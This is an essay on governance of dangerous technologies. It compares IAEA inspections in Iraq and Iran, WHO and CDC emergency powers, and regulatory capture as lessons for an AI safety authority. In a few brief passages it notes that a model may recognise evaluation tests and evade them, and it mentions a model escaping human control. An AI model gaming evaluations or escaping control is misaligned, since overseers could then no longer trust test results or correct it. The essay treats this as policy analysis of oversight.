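International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year during the 1980s and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working to enrich uranium with electromagnets, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The agency discovered the scale of the project only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away.

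The agency already had the right to ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site but hadn't used it in Iraq. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nonproliferation Treaty.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights. A government that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and related research. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

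Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the power to go almost anywhere. On 7 March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He said documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger weren't authentic, and some aluminium tubes that worried the US government were unlikely to be for centrifuges. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States invaded Iraq that month, and in 2004 its own search team reported that Iraq hadn't restarted the programme.

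The inspectors were more accurate than the American and British governments, largely because they could go and look, but their findings did not stop the invasion of Iraq.

### Losing sight of Iran's uranium

Inspectors had unusually good access to Iran after its 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the deal had provided for. The IAEA (2025) says it can never fully reconstruct what it lost track of after that, including how many centrifuges Iran had made.

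In May 2025 the IAEA reported that three undeclared sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the agency had "no credible indications" of a current one. But Iran was building up a stock of highly enriched uranium, which no other country without nuclear weapons was producing. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna replied that nobody had any evidence of diversion to military purposes.

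On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), refers to failures to cooperate since 2019. It says the agency couldn't verify that no material had gone to weapons, which is a much weaker claim than that some had. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in later that month.

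The vote almost certainly didn't cause the attack, because an attack on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. But the vote did hurt the inspectors' standing in Tehran. Iran suspended cooperation in late June. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran did so because the agency hadn't condemned the attacks and because it had safety concerns.

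The Board passed three more resolutions, the last two with more votes in favour, but none of them reopened the bombed sites.

| Board resolution | For, against, abstaining | What the Board did | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks |
| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Asked for information on the enriched uranium | Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at bombed sites |
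| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Regretted that Iran had put nothing right in a year | Iran allowed no inspections over the summer |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Inspectors visited one undamaged power station |

Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, says the November resolution prompted the cancellation. By then inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a longer war. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says that September's referral was the first in 20 years, and that new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Baruch had wanted to rule out such vetoes.

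By November the agency's best figure for the stockpile was still 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with the estimate by the current director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could make up to ten bombs if it chose to. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, so it has missed about 17 checks in a row.

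Iran told the agency that it couldn't discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or misuse what inspectors learned. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented the inspectors' return, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (Press TV, 2026) describes a bill by some Iranian MPs to leave the treaty, which a country can do with three months' notice.

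Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that inspectors had watched the stockpile grow for years but couldn't stop it, and that the bombs destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. But the bombing left outsiders unable to find material for about ten weapons, and the agency doesn't know exactly where at Isfahan a fourth enrichment plant is. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that an earlier strike, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined secret weapons programme.

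### Five countries that keep their bombs

The Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other country that joins promises never to get any and accepts inspections. In return, these countries keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

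The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes permanent an inequality the Soviet Union objected to in 1946, by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons and barring its other members from getting them. The five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so they can veto penalties against themselves and their allies. India refused to sign, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel never joined either. In June 2025, Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, attacked nuclear sites in Iran, a treaty member whose sites were under international inspection.

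There is a serious case for the treaty. Nearly every country joined, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. A country without nuclear weapons also benefits if its neighbours have none, whatever the great powers do. The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, though mostly because the Cold War ended. By Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, the treaty does well on consent and on being better than the likely alternative, but badly on integrity, because after more than half a century the five nuclear powers it recognises show no sign of giving up their last weapons.

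That weakness matters in practice because a government that thinks the rules exist to protect someone else's advantage will do as little as it can get away with, and it will find sympathisers when others try to punish it.

### Did the rules slow the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The difference doesn't prove that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, since countries that never wanted a bomb had good reason to sign it.

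Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used countries' behaviour towards other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make treaty commitments, then compared similar countries inside and outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction depends on how accurate the estimates of willingness are, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty had no effect.

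Other scholars credit security conditions and American pressure instead. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a country tries for a bomb when it faces a serious threat and has no reliable protector, and that it succeeds only if it is strong enough to finish before somebody stops it. American alliances and pressure did much to keep South Korea and Taiwan from getting the bomb. Miller found in 2014 that the threat of US sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but that sanctions seldom stopped countries that had already begun.

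Jacques Hymans attributes the declining success of nuclear weapons projects more to dictators' mismanagement of their own scientists than to outside restraint. By his count, all seven countries that launched serious projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. The United States couldn't threaten Taiwan over a secret laboratory it didn't know about, and inspections helped expose such work. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman go further and describe the regime as collusion between the superpowers, which both wanted fewer nuclear rivals and used the treaty and inspectors to coordinate. If they are right, the agency's modest powers worked because the strongest states wanted the same thing. That is also the best explanation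 of why the agency's powers achieved so little in Iran once those states had fallen out.

### An IAEA for AI?

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed a similar idea the next month. Some researchers want more than inspections and audits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, says that Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

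Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House replied in 2023 that the nuclear model wouldn't work for AI. Their objection is partly physical. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) also observes that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. AI has many components, and some resemble uranium more than others do.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Trained models |
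|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | No, and very few factories can make them | Yes, in hours |
| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | They can count chips, but it is harder to tell what the chips are computing | Only by testing, and a model may recognise the test |
| Does the dangerous amount stay the same? | Roughly | No, it falls as methods improve | Any single copy may be enough |
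| Who has it? | Governments and licensed firms | Mostly companies | Companies, and anyone at all if the developer publishes the model |

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, so most proposals for an AI agency start with them. The main problem is in the third row. If the computing power needed to match a model falls 60-fold a year, as MIRI's governance team thought possible, that would be like the 25 kg that inspectors look for shrinking to about 400 grams within a year. An agency would therefore find it much easier to monitor the newest and largest models than to keep last year's abilities from everyone else.

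Mauricio Baker compared checking an AI treaty with nuclear arms control in 2023 and was fairly optimistic. He thought the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, if governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and built at least a partial system early. The IAEA's history supports his advice to start early, since the agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima and got its wider inspection rights 40 years after that.

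Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as normal technology, reject nonproliferation as a goal. They argue that governments couldn't enforce it and that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse. Their argument is persuasive for abilities that will soon be easy to get anyway, but less so for a model that escapes human control, because the first such model might do its damage before anybody had adapted.

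The political lessons of nuclear nonproliferation apply to AI better than the technical ones. A treaty that let today's leading American and Chinese companies keep building frontier models but barred everyone else would be a worse version of the nuclear bargain, because frontier models, unlike bombs, earn their owners billions. Countries that gave up building these models would want something in return, probably access to the models others build. If the agency that judged the models' safety also arranged that access, its staff would have a reason to call them safe, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors.

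Inspectors would also learn exactly where each country's data centres were and what they could do. In the 1990s the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government, and Iran's complaint about the $20 million reward shows that suspicion of inspectors hasn't gone away. A government won't let inspectors in if it expects their findings to be used to choose targets for an attack, so an AI treaty would need a rule against attacking inspected sites, and its strongest members would have to follow it.

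## What do public health agencies show about emergency powers?

A new virus can reach several continents within weeks, so public health agencies have to decide what to do before they know how bad an outbreak will be. An AI safety authority would often be in the same position. Critics have accused both the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of doing too much in some crises and too little in others.

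### The WHO acts first and gets the law later

Until 2007 the WHO's rules for outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, covered only a few known diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO could make recommendations only after a government reported an outbreak, and governments often kept quiet for fear of losing trade or prestige.

SARS, then an unknown form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO soon heard about it from other sources. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes how the WHO then exceeded its mandate. It issued a global alert in March 2003, and in April it began warning travellers to avoid the worst-affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada. No government had authorised it to do that. It also broke its habit of never criticising members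 in public by attacking China for suppressing information.

The WHO's travel warnings weren't legally binding, but Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) point out that they still affected the political and economic interests of the places concerned. When the WHO advised against unnecessary travel to Toronto on 23 April, Canadian officials protested loudly while working to meet its conditions for lifting the warning, which the WHO did a week later.

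Health workers stopped SARS that summer, after fewer than 1,000 deaths. Governments had been discussing new regulations since the mid-1990s without much progress, and they now used the WHO's response as a model. Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, an emergency works like this:

1. A government must report any event that might become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on information from other sources.
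2. The WHO's director-general chooses a committee of experts from an existing roster and asks for its advice.
3. The director-general alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".
4. The director-general recommends measures, which lapse after three months unless renewed. Governments can ignore them.

The WHO had exceeded its powers, and two years later its members permanently gave it most of the powers it had taken. Their approval carries some weight, because they negotiated over the details and could have refused.

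### Swine flu and the secret committee

The first test came in 2009, when swine flu, a new strain of influenza, spread from Mexico. WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 25 April and a pandemic on 11 June. Between the two declarations, the WHO removed from its website a statement that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic, and that the declaration directly triggered 11 of them. Those governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. The WHO had kept the names of everyone on its emergency committee except the chair secret, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. When it published the names in August 2010, many members turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited.

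The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had already held an inquiry and condemned the lack of openness when the WHO's own review committee reported in 2011. The committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, and thought the new wording matched what the WHO had always meant by a pandemic. But it criticised the secrecy, the poor handling of conflicts of interest and the failure to explain the change of wording. Chan had appointed the committee's members, so they weren't fully independent, though they questioned outside critics in public.

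The WHO's decision to declare an emergency over H1N1 flu in April 2009 is easier to defend than its decision to keep its expert advisers' names and interests secret. Nobody knew then how deadly the virus would be, and researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. If the WHO had published the names and interests at the start, governments could have judged the advice for themselves.

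Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of a wider danger, the "emergency trap", in which an organisation that has emergency powers finds it easier and more tempting to treat the next problem as an emergency. They suggest that one body, perhaps a committee of member states, should declare emergencies and another should choose the measures.

### Too late for Ebola

Five years later the WHO made the opposite mistake and acted too late. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO waited until 8 August to declare an emergency, only the third in its history, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The WHO’s new emergency powers* noted at the time. More than 900 people had died by then, and over 11,000 died in all.

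The Associated Press later obtained internal documents in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Delay is especially harmful when a disease spreads exponentially. If cases double every four weeks, an eight-week delay means four times as many patients when the response begins.

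The WHO may have hesitated partly because of the criticism over swine flu and partly because it had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half. The episode is a problem for the idea of the emergency trap, because the WHO had the power to declare an emergency and was reluctant to use it. A committee of member states would probably have been even slower, since the affected governments would have lobbied it.

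Another solution is to let more than one body declare an emergency. During the mpox outbreak of 2024, Africa's public health agency declared a continental emergency before the WHO declared a global one, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?*. This protects against one organisation being too timid to act, but it lets the most alarmed body decide when the emergency begins, which brings back the unilateralist's curse.

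### When do emergency powers last?

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how international bodies often respond to a crisis by stretching the limits of their authority. In a book published the same year, Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain why some of these powers become permanent (a "ratchet") and others shrink again (a "rollback").

*International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, argues that the outcome of a dispute over emergency powers depends on which side is more persuasive about whether the powers were proportionate. Supporters do better if people still see the crisis as severe and the measures visibly worked, while opponents do better if the measures violated rights that nearly everyone accepts.

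He compares two things the UN Security Council did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It imposed permanent legal duties on every country, and it put terrorism suspects on a blacklist with no way to appeal. The practice of imposing permanent duties survived and spread to other subjects. The blacklist led to years of lawsuits, including a defeat in the European Union's highest court, and the Council eventually accepted some limits. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both practices, so the support of powerful countries doesn't explain the difference.

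The table applies his test to the WHO. He discusses SARS and swine flu himself.

| Outbreak | Did the crisis seem severe? | Did the WHO's measures seem to work? | What happened to its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Yes, and people feared more new diseases | Yes | Governments wrote most of them into law |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Less than people had feared | Doubtful | The WHO kept them but had to be more open |
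| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | They came too late | Governments added an emergency fund and a larger emergencies programme |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes, for years | Disputed | Governments made modest additions |

The theory explains SARS well. It also explains the direction of the changes after swine flu, though "rollback" is a strong word for them, since the director-general can still declare an emergency alone. Ebola doesn't quite fit, because the theory is about powers an organisation has used, and the complaint in 2014 was that the WHO hadn't used them. The theory also risks being circular, because it can explain any result if researchers judge which arguments were persuasive by looking at who won.

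It still suggests a problem for AI safety. When an authority halts a dangerous model, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. The public could think a necessary halt was as needless as the unused vaccines of 2009, and an authority that was right several times in a row might lose its powers over what looked like false alarms.

### After Covid-19

The WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. It praised China's openness, and critics accused it of deferring to the Chinese government. WHO members then started two sets of negotiations to strengthen the rules for health emergencies.

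The first produced amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. They don't include the intermediate level that Stocking's panel had wanted, which would have let the WHO warn the world before it was ready to declare a full emergency. The US government rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying that they threatened American sovereignty.

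The second produced the Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. The WHO calls it legally binding, but it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The text also denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

Countries can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Negotiators had hoped to finish by May 2026, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a new target of May 2027.

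*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September member states were still discussing which pathogens the PABS annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom its advisory group should report. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's original negotiators disagreed, according to *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026). By late 2026, nearly seven years after COVID-19 appeared, the main new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, was still not in force.

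On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He blamed the organisation's handling of Covid-19 and its failure to show independence from its members' political influence. The United States had been its largest funder, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

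Kreuder-Sonnen's theory barely covers this kind of setback. A rich member can weaken an international body by leaving it, so Trump didn't need to persuade other governments that the WHO's powers were disproportionate. An AI agency that depended on one or two countries for its money, chips or experts would be similarly vulnerable.

### From a virus to the rent

A national agency such as the CDC can issue orders that people must obey, which the WHO can't do. In September 2020, under Trump, the CDC used that power to stop landlords across the United States from evicting many tenants who couldn't pay their rent. Congress had banned some evictions that March, but its ban had run out. Landlords who broke the CDC's order faced heavy fines and up to a year in jail.

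The CDC relied on the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The act lets federal health officials make the rules they judge necessary to stop diseases spreading between states. It gives examples, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and then adds "other measures". The CDC got from there to housing in five steps:

1. Tenants who have lost their income will face eviction.
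2. Many of them will move in with relatives or go to shelters.
3. People in crowded housing can't easily keep away from someone who is infected.
4. The virus will therefore spread faster, including across state lines.
5. A ban on evictions is therefore a measure to stop disease spreading between states.

Each step is plausible, and there was some evidence for the whole chain. The epidemiologist Kathryn Leifheit and colleagues compared states that had ended their own eviction bans with states that hadn't, and estimated that ending the bans led to about 433,700 extra Covid cases and 10,700 extra deaths by September 2020. They allowed for other restrictions such as mask rules, but the states may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

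But the same reasoning has no obvious limit. In June 2021 the Supreme Court let the CDC's eviction ban continue by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, nevertheless wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority and that any extension past July would need a new law. Congress didn't pass one. On 3 August the CDC announced a new ban for counties where the virus was spreading quickly. President Joe Biden admitted that most of the legal scholars consulted thought it unlikely to survive in court, but he hoped to gain time to pay out rental aid.

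The Supreme Court ended the ban on 26 August, by six votes to three. The majority held that the examples in the 1944 act deal directly with infected people, animals or objects, while evictions affect the spread of disease only indirectly, because some evicted tenants might move to another state while infected. The judges asked whether, if that link was enough, the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries to sick people, or free computers so that people could work from home.

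Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He argued that the act's wording was broad enough to allow the eviction ban, and that the CDC could already impose quarantines, which restrict people more. Congress had also extended the CDC's first ban for a month that winter, which suggested that it accepted the agency's reading of the law. Covid cases were rising fast, and Breyer thought the court shouldn't decide such a serious question without full argument.

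Breyer's point about Congress is good, but it also shows that the government could ask Congress and get an answer. By August 2021 the ban was 11 months old, so the emergency no longer explained why the CDC was deciding alone. The majority was right to worry about a power that could extend to almost anything through a long enough chain of causes. A law that let an AI authority take "any necessary measures" against catastrophe would have the same flaw. The authority could start with AI models, move on to chips and power stations, and end up deciding what scientists may publish.

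Trump told health officials to consider banning evictions, and Biden's administration revived the ban after failing to get one from Congress. Both presidents wanted a housing policy, and the CDC had a broadly worded law it could use. The case therefore doesn't closely fit the usual picture of mission creep, in which an agency looks for more work.

The government also used the CDC's powers for immigration policy. Another part of the 1944 act lets officials keep people out of the country to prevent disease. From March 2020 the government used it to expel migrants at the border without hearing their asylum claims. The Associated Press reported that CDC experts had seen no valid public health reason for the order, and that Vice-President Mike Pence told the agency's director to issue it anyway. Border agents used the order more than 2.5 million times before it ended in May 2023.

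### Did the wider remit weaken the agency?

The CDC began in 1946 as a small agency fighting malaria in the American South. It now also works on smoking, obesity, injuries, drug overdoses and much else. Critics argue that it lost its focus, and they point to early 2020, when it sent out faulty Covid-19 tests and left the country with very little testing for several weeks. In 2022 its director, Rochelle Walensky, accepted that its performance hadn't reliably met expectations and announced a reorganisation.

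The reply is that the threats to people's health have changed. Heart disease and cancer kill far more Americans than malaria does. Chronic disease and infection are also hard to separate, since people with obesity or diabetes were more likely to die of Covid-19. And Congress sets separate budgets for many of the CDC's programmes, so closing the anti-smoking programme wouldn't have sent its money to the laboratory that made the tests.

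The faulty tests are weak evidence for the critics. Investigators blamed contamination and poor quality control in the CDC's laboratories, which can happen even in an agency with a single job. The eviction ban is better evidence, because it drew the CDC into a long legal fight over housing during a pandemic. Using emergency powers on more subjects is much riskier than studying more causes of death.

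### Who lost trust, and why?

Surveys agree that Americans' trust in the CDC has fallen a long way.

| Pollster | What it measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | Adults who rated the public health system positively | 43% in 2009 | 34% in 2021 |
| Gallup | Adults who thought the CDC was doing an excellent or good job | 64% in 2019 | 40% in 2021 |
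| KFF | Adults who trusted the CDC for reliable information on the coronavirus | 83% in April 2020 | 67% in September 2020 |
| KFF | Adults who trusted the CDC for reliable information on vaccines | 63% in September 2023 | 50% in September 2025 |

The questions differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. The causes are also hard to separate. The CDC made mistakes, changed its advice on masks, and became associated with unpopular restrictions. During the same months, Trump and other politicians attacked its advice, and false claims about the virus spread online.

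In KFF's 2020 polls, Republicans' trust in the CDC fell from 90% to 60% in five months. The second poll ended before the agency's eviction ban took effect, so the ban can't have caused that drop, though it may have reduced trust later.

Doctors and hospitals also lost trust, even though they hadn't banned evictions. In one large set of surveys, the share of adults with a lot of trust in them fell from about 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. An agency that stayed strictly within its remit might have kept more trust, but it would probably still have lost a good deal.

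### Power passes to whoever comes next

In the period covered by the last row of the table, the CDC came under the control of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who became US health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 outside experts on the panel that advises the agency on vaccines, and chose their replacements. In September the new panel recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, as Lee (2025) reports in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*.

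Four people led the CDC in just over a year. Susan Monarez, its Senate-confirmed director, lasted less than a month in the summer of 2025. She testified that Kennedy had fired her for refusing to approve the panel's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Two acting directors followed. The Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz in August by 51 votes to 44 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director*, 2026). In *The CDC director’s job just got a lot more complicated*, Madad and Bhadelia (2026) describe an agency handling several outbreaks under political pressure and with far fewer staff.

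In January 2026 the CDC also cut its list of vaccines recommended for all children, taking Denmark's shorter list as a model. A federal court blocked the change in March because the government hadn't followed the legal procedure for changing the list or rebuilding the panel, according to *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) in Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Kennedy. The government appealed, and in August Trump signed an executive order that again recommended fewer vaccines. The lawsuit was still going on in October, according to APHA, a public health association and one of the plaintiffs.

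Kennedy's supporters have a serious reply to these complaints, which is that Trump won an election after promising him a large role in health policy, and the Senate confirmed him. Trust in the CDC had already fallen, which Kennedy blamed partly on mission creep. If experts could stop elected leaders from controlling an agency whenever the experts disliked the result, the agency would be accountable to nobody. But this also means that people who create a powerful agency can't expect it to stay under leaders who share their views. The scientists who built up the CDC's authority over vaccines wanted more children vaccinated, but their successors used that authority to recommend fewer vaccines.

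Public health agencies could also have a large effect by not using their power. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. Another agency had approved it, but the CDC's process for advising doctors on vaccines had stalled. An AI regulator that had to approve every new model could likewise stop the whole industry by doing nothing, or approve only the companies favored by the politicians who control it.

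Some of the CDC's powers were easier to replace than others. By August, 30 states had said they would no longer rely solely on its vaccine advice, according to CIDRAP's *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*. They could do this because states set their own school vaccine rules and doctors' associations publish their own recommendations. But a federal programme that buys vaccines for poorer children depends on the CDC's decisions. CIDRAP's *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children* reports that in September 2026 those children had to wait for Covid-19 vaccines because the agency hadn't acted.

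The vaccine panel was the weakest safeguard because the health secretary could replace all its members at once. The WHO's director-general also chooses the experts who advise on emergencies. If the head of an AI authority could appoint and dismiss the scientists who judged whether a model was dangerous, the head could end their independence at any time.

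## How do safety institutions drift from their mission or get captured?

Kennedy changed the CDC's advice on vaccines by replacing the people who gave it. But an institution can also drift from its mission while the same people stay in charge and still believe in that mission. Researchers have spent more than a century studying how this happens, mostly in political parties, government agencies and international organisations. By late 2026 the main AI safety institutions were old enough for some useful comparisons with these earlier cases.

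### How a cause becomes an organisation

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German sociologist Robert Michels asked why a few leaders controlled even the socialist parties that campaigned for democracy. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party. Hundreds of thousands of members can't edit a newspaper or negotiate together, so they hire officials. The officials become experts, control what the members hear, and come to depend on the party for their income and status. Eventually they avoid anything that might lead the government to crush the party, including the revolution it was supposed to bring about. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

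This pattern has exceptions. In 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union where two rival parties had fought real elections for decades, so someone always had a reason to expose the leaders' mistakes. Few AI companies or campaign groups have an organised internal opposition.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes a different mechanism, co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to protect itself from them. The US government had set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. The authority needed local support, so it let agricultural colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers, run its farm programme. These allies defended the authority in Washington, but they also got it to give up its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its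 reservoirs. Poorer farmers gained little from the programme.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explain in *Rules for the World* (2004) why international bodies keep expanding, and why they sometimes fail terribly while following their rules. The International Monetary Fund began by lending to countries with temporary trouble paying for imports. When its programmes failed, its economists tended to conclude that they needed to change more of the country's economy, so they began to reform taxes, banks and pensions too. In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials applied the rule that peacekeepers stay neutral and use little force. They saw the massacres as part of a civil war, where neutrality made sense, and didn't press for a force that could stop a genocide. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by correctly running its standard tests on a model that has learned to recognise them.

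### Capture, and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule might cost each of 100 million customers $1 and give five companies $20 million each. No customer would give up an afternoon to fight it, but each company could spend millions defending it. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where more farmers used lorries and where lorries threatened the railways less.

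Stigler's theory made capture easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people often infer it from a policy they dislike. They want an accuser to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. Show that the policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry tried to bring about the change, and that its efforts could plausibly have caused it.

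Many accusations of capture stop after the second step. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission was friendly to reactor builders, but Congress had told it to promote them. Carpenter showed in 2004 that established drug companies could get faster approvals from an honest regulator because its officials already knew them well. A future AI regulator might approve Google's models faster than a newcomer's for the same reason.

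Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry captures a regulator to get weaker rules.

| | What happens | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission creep | The institution does more than its purpose covers | Staff start new work that no law or charter mentions | Elected politicians asked for the work, as with the CDC's ban on evictions |
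| Mission drift | The purpose weakens but the institution keeps its power | It drops promises when they become expensive | It replaces them with something at least as demanding |
| Capture | Decisions serve a narrow group | Decisions repeatedly favour the group, which worked to get them | The group opposed the decisions, or something else explains them |

### The board that lost to its employees

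OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that wouldn't need to make money. In its April 2018 charter, it said its main duty was to humanity. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with a careful rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

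OpenAI's research cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later. Employees received a stake in the profits. Much as Selznick would have expected, the investors and employees OpenAI needed now had a financial interest in its decisions.

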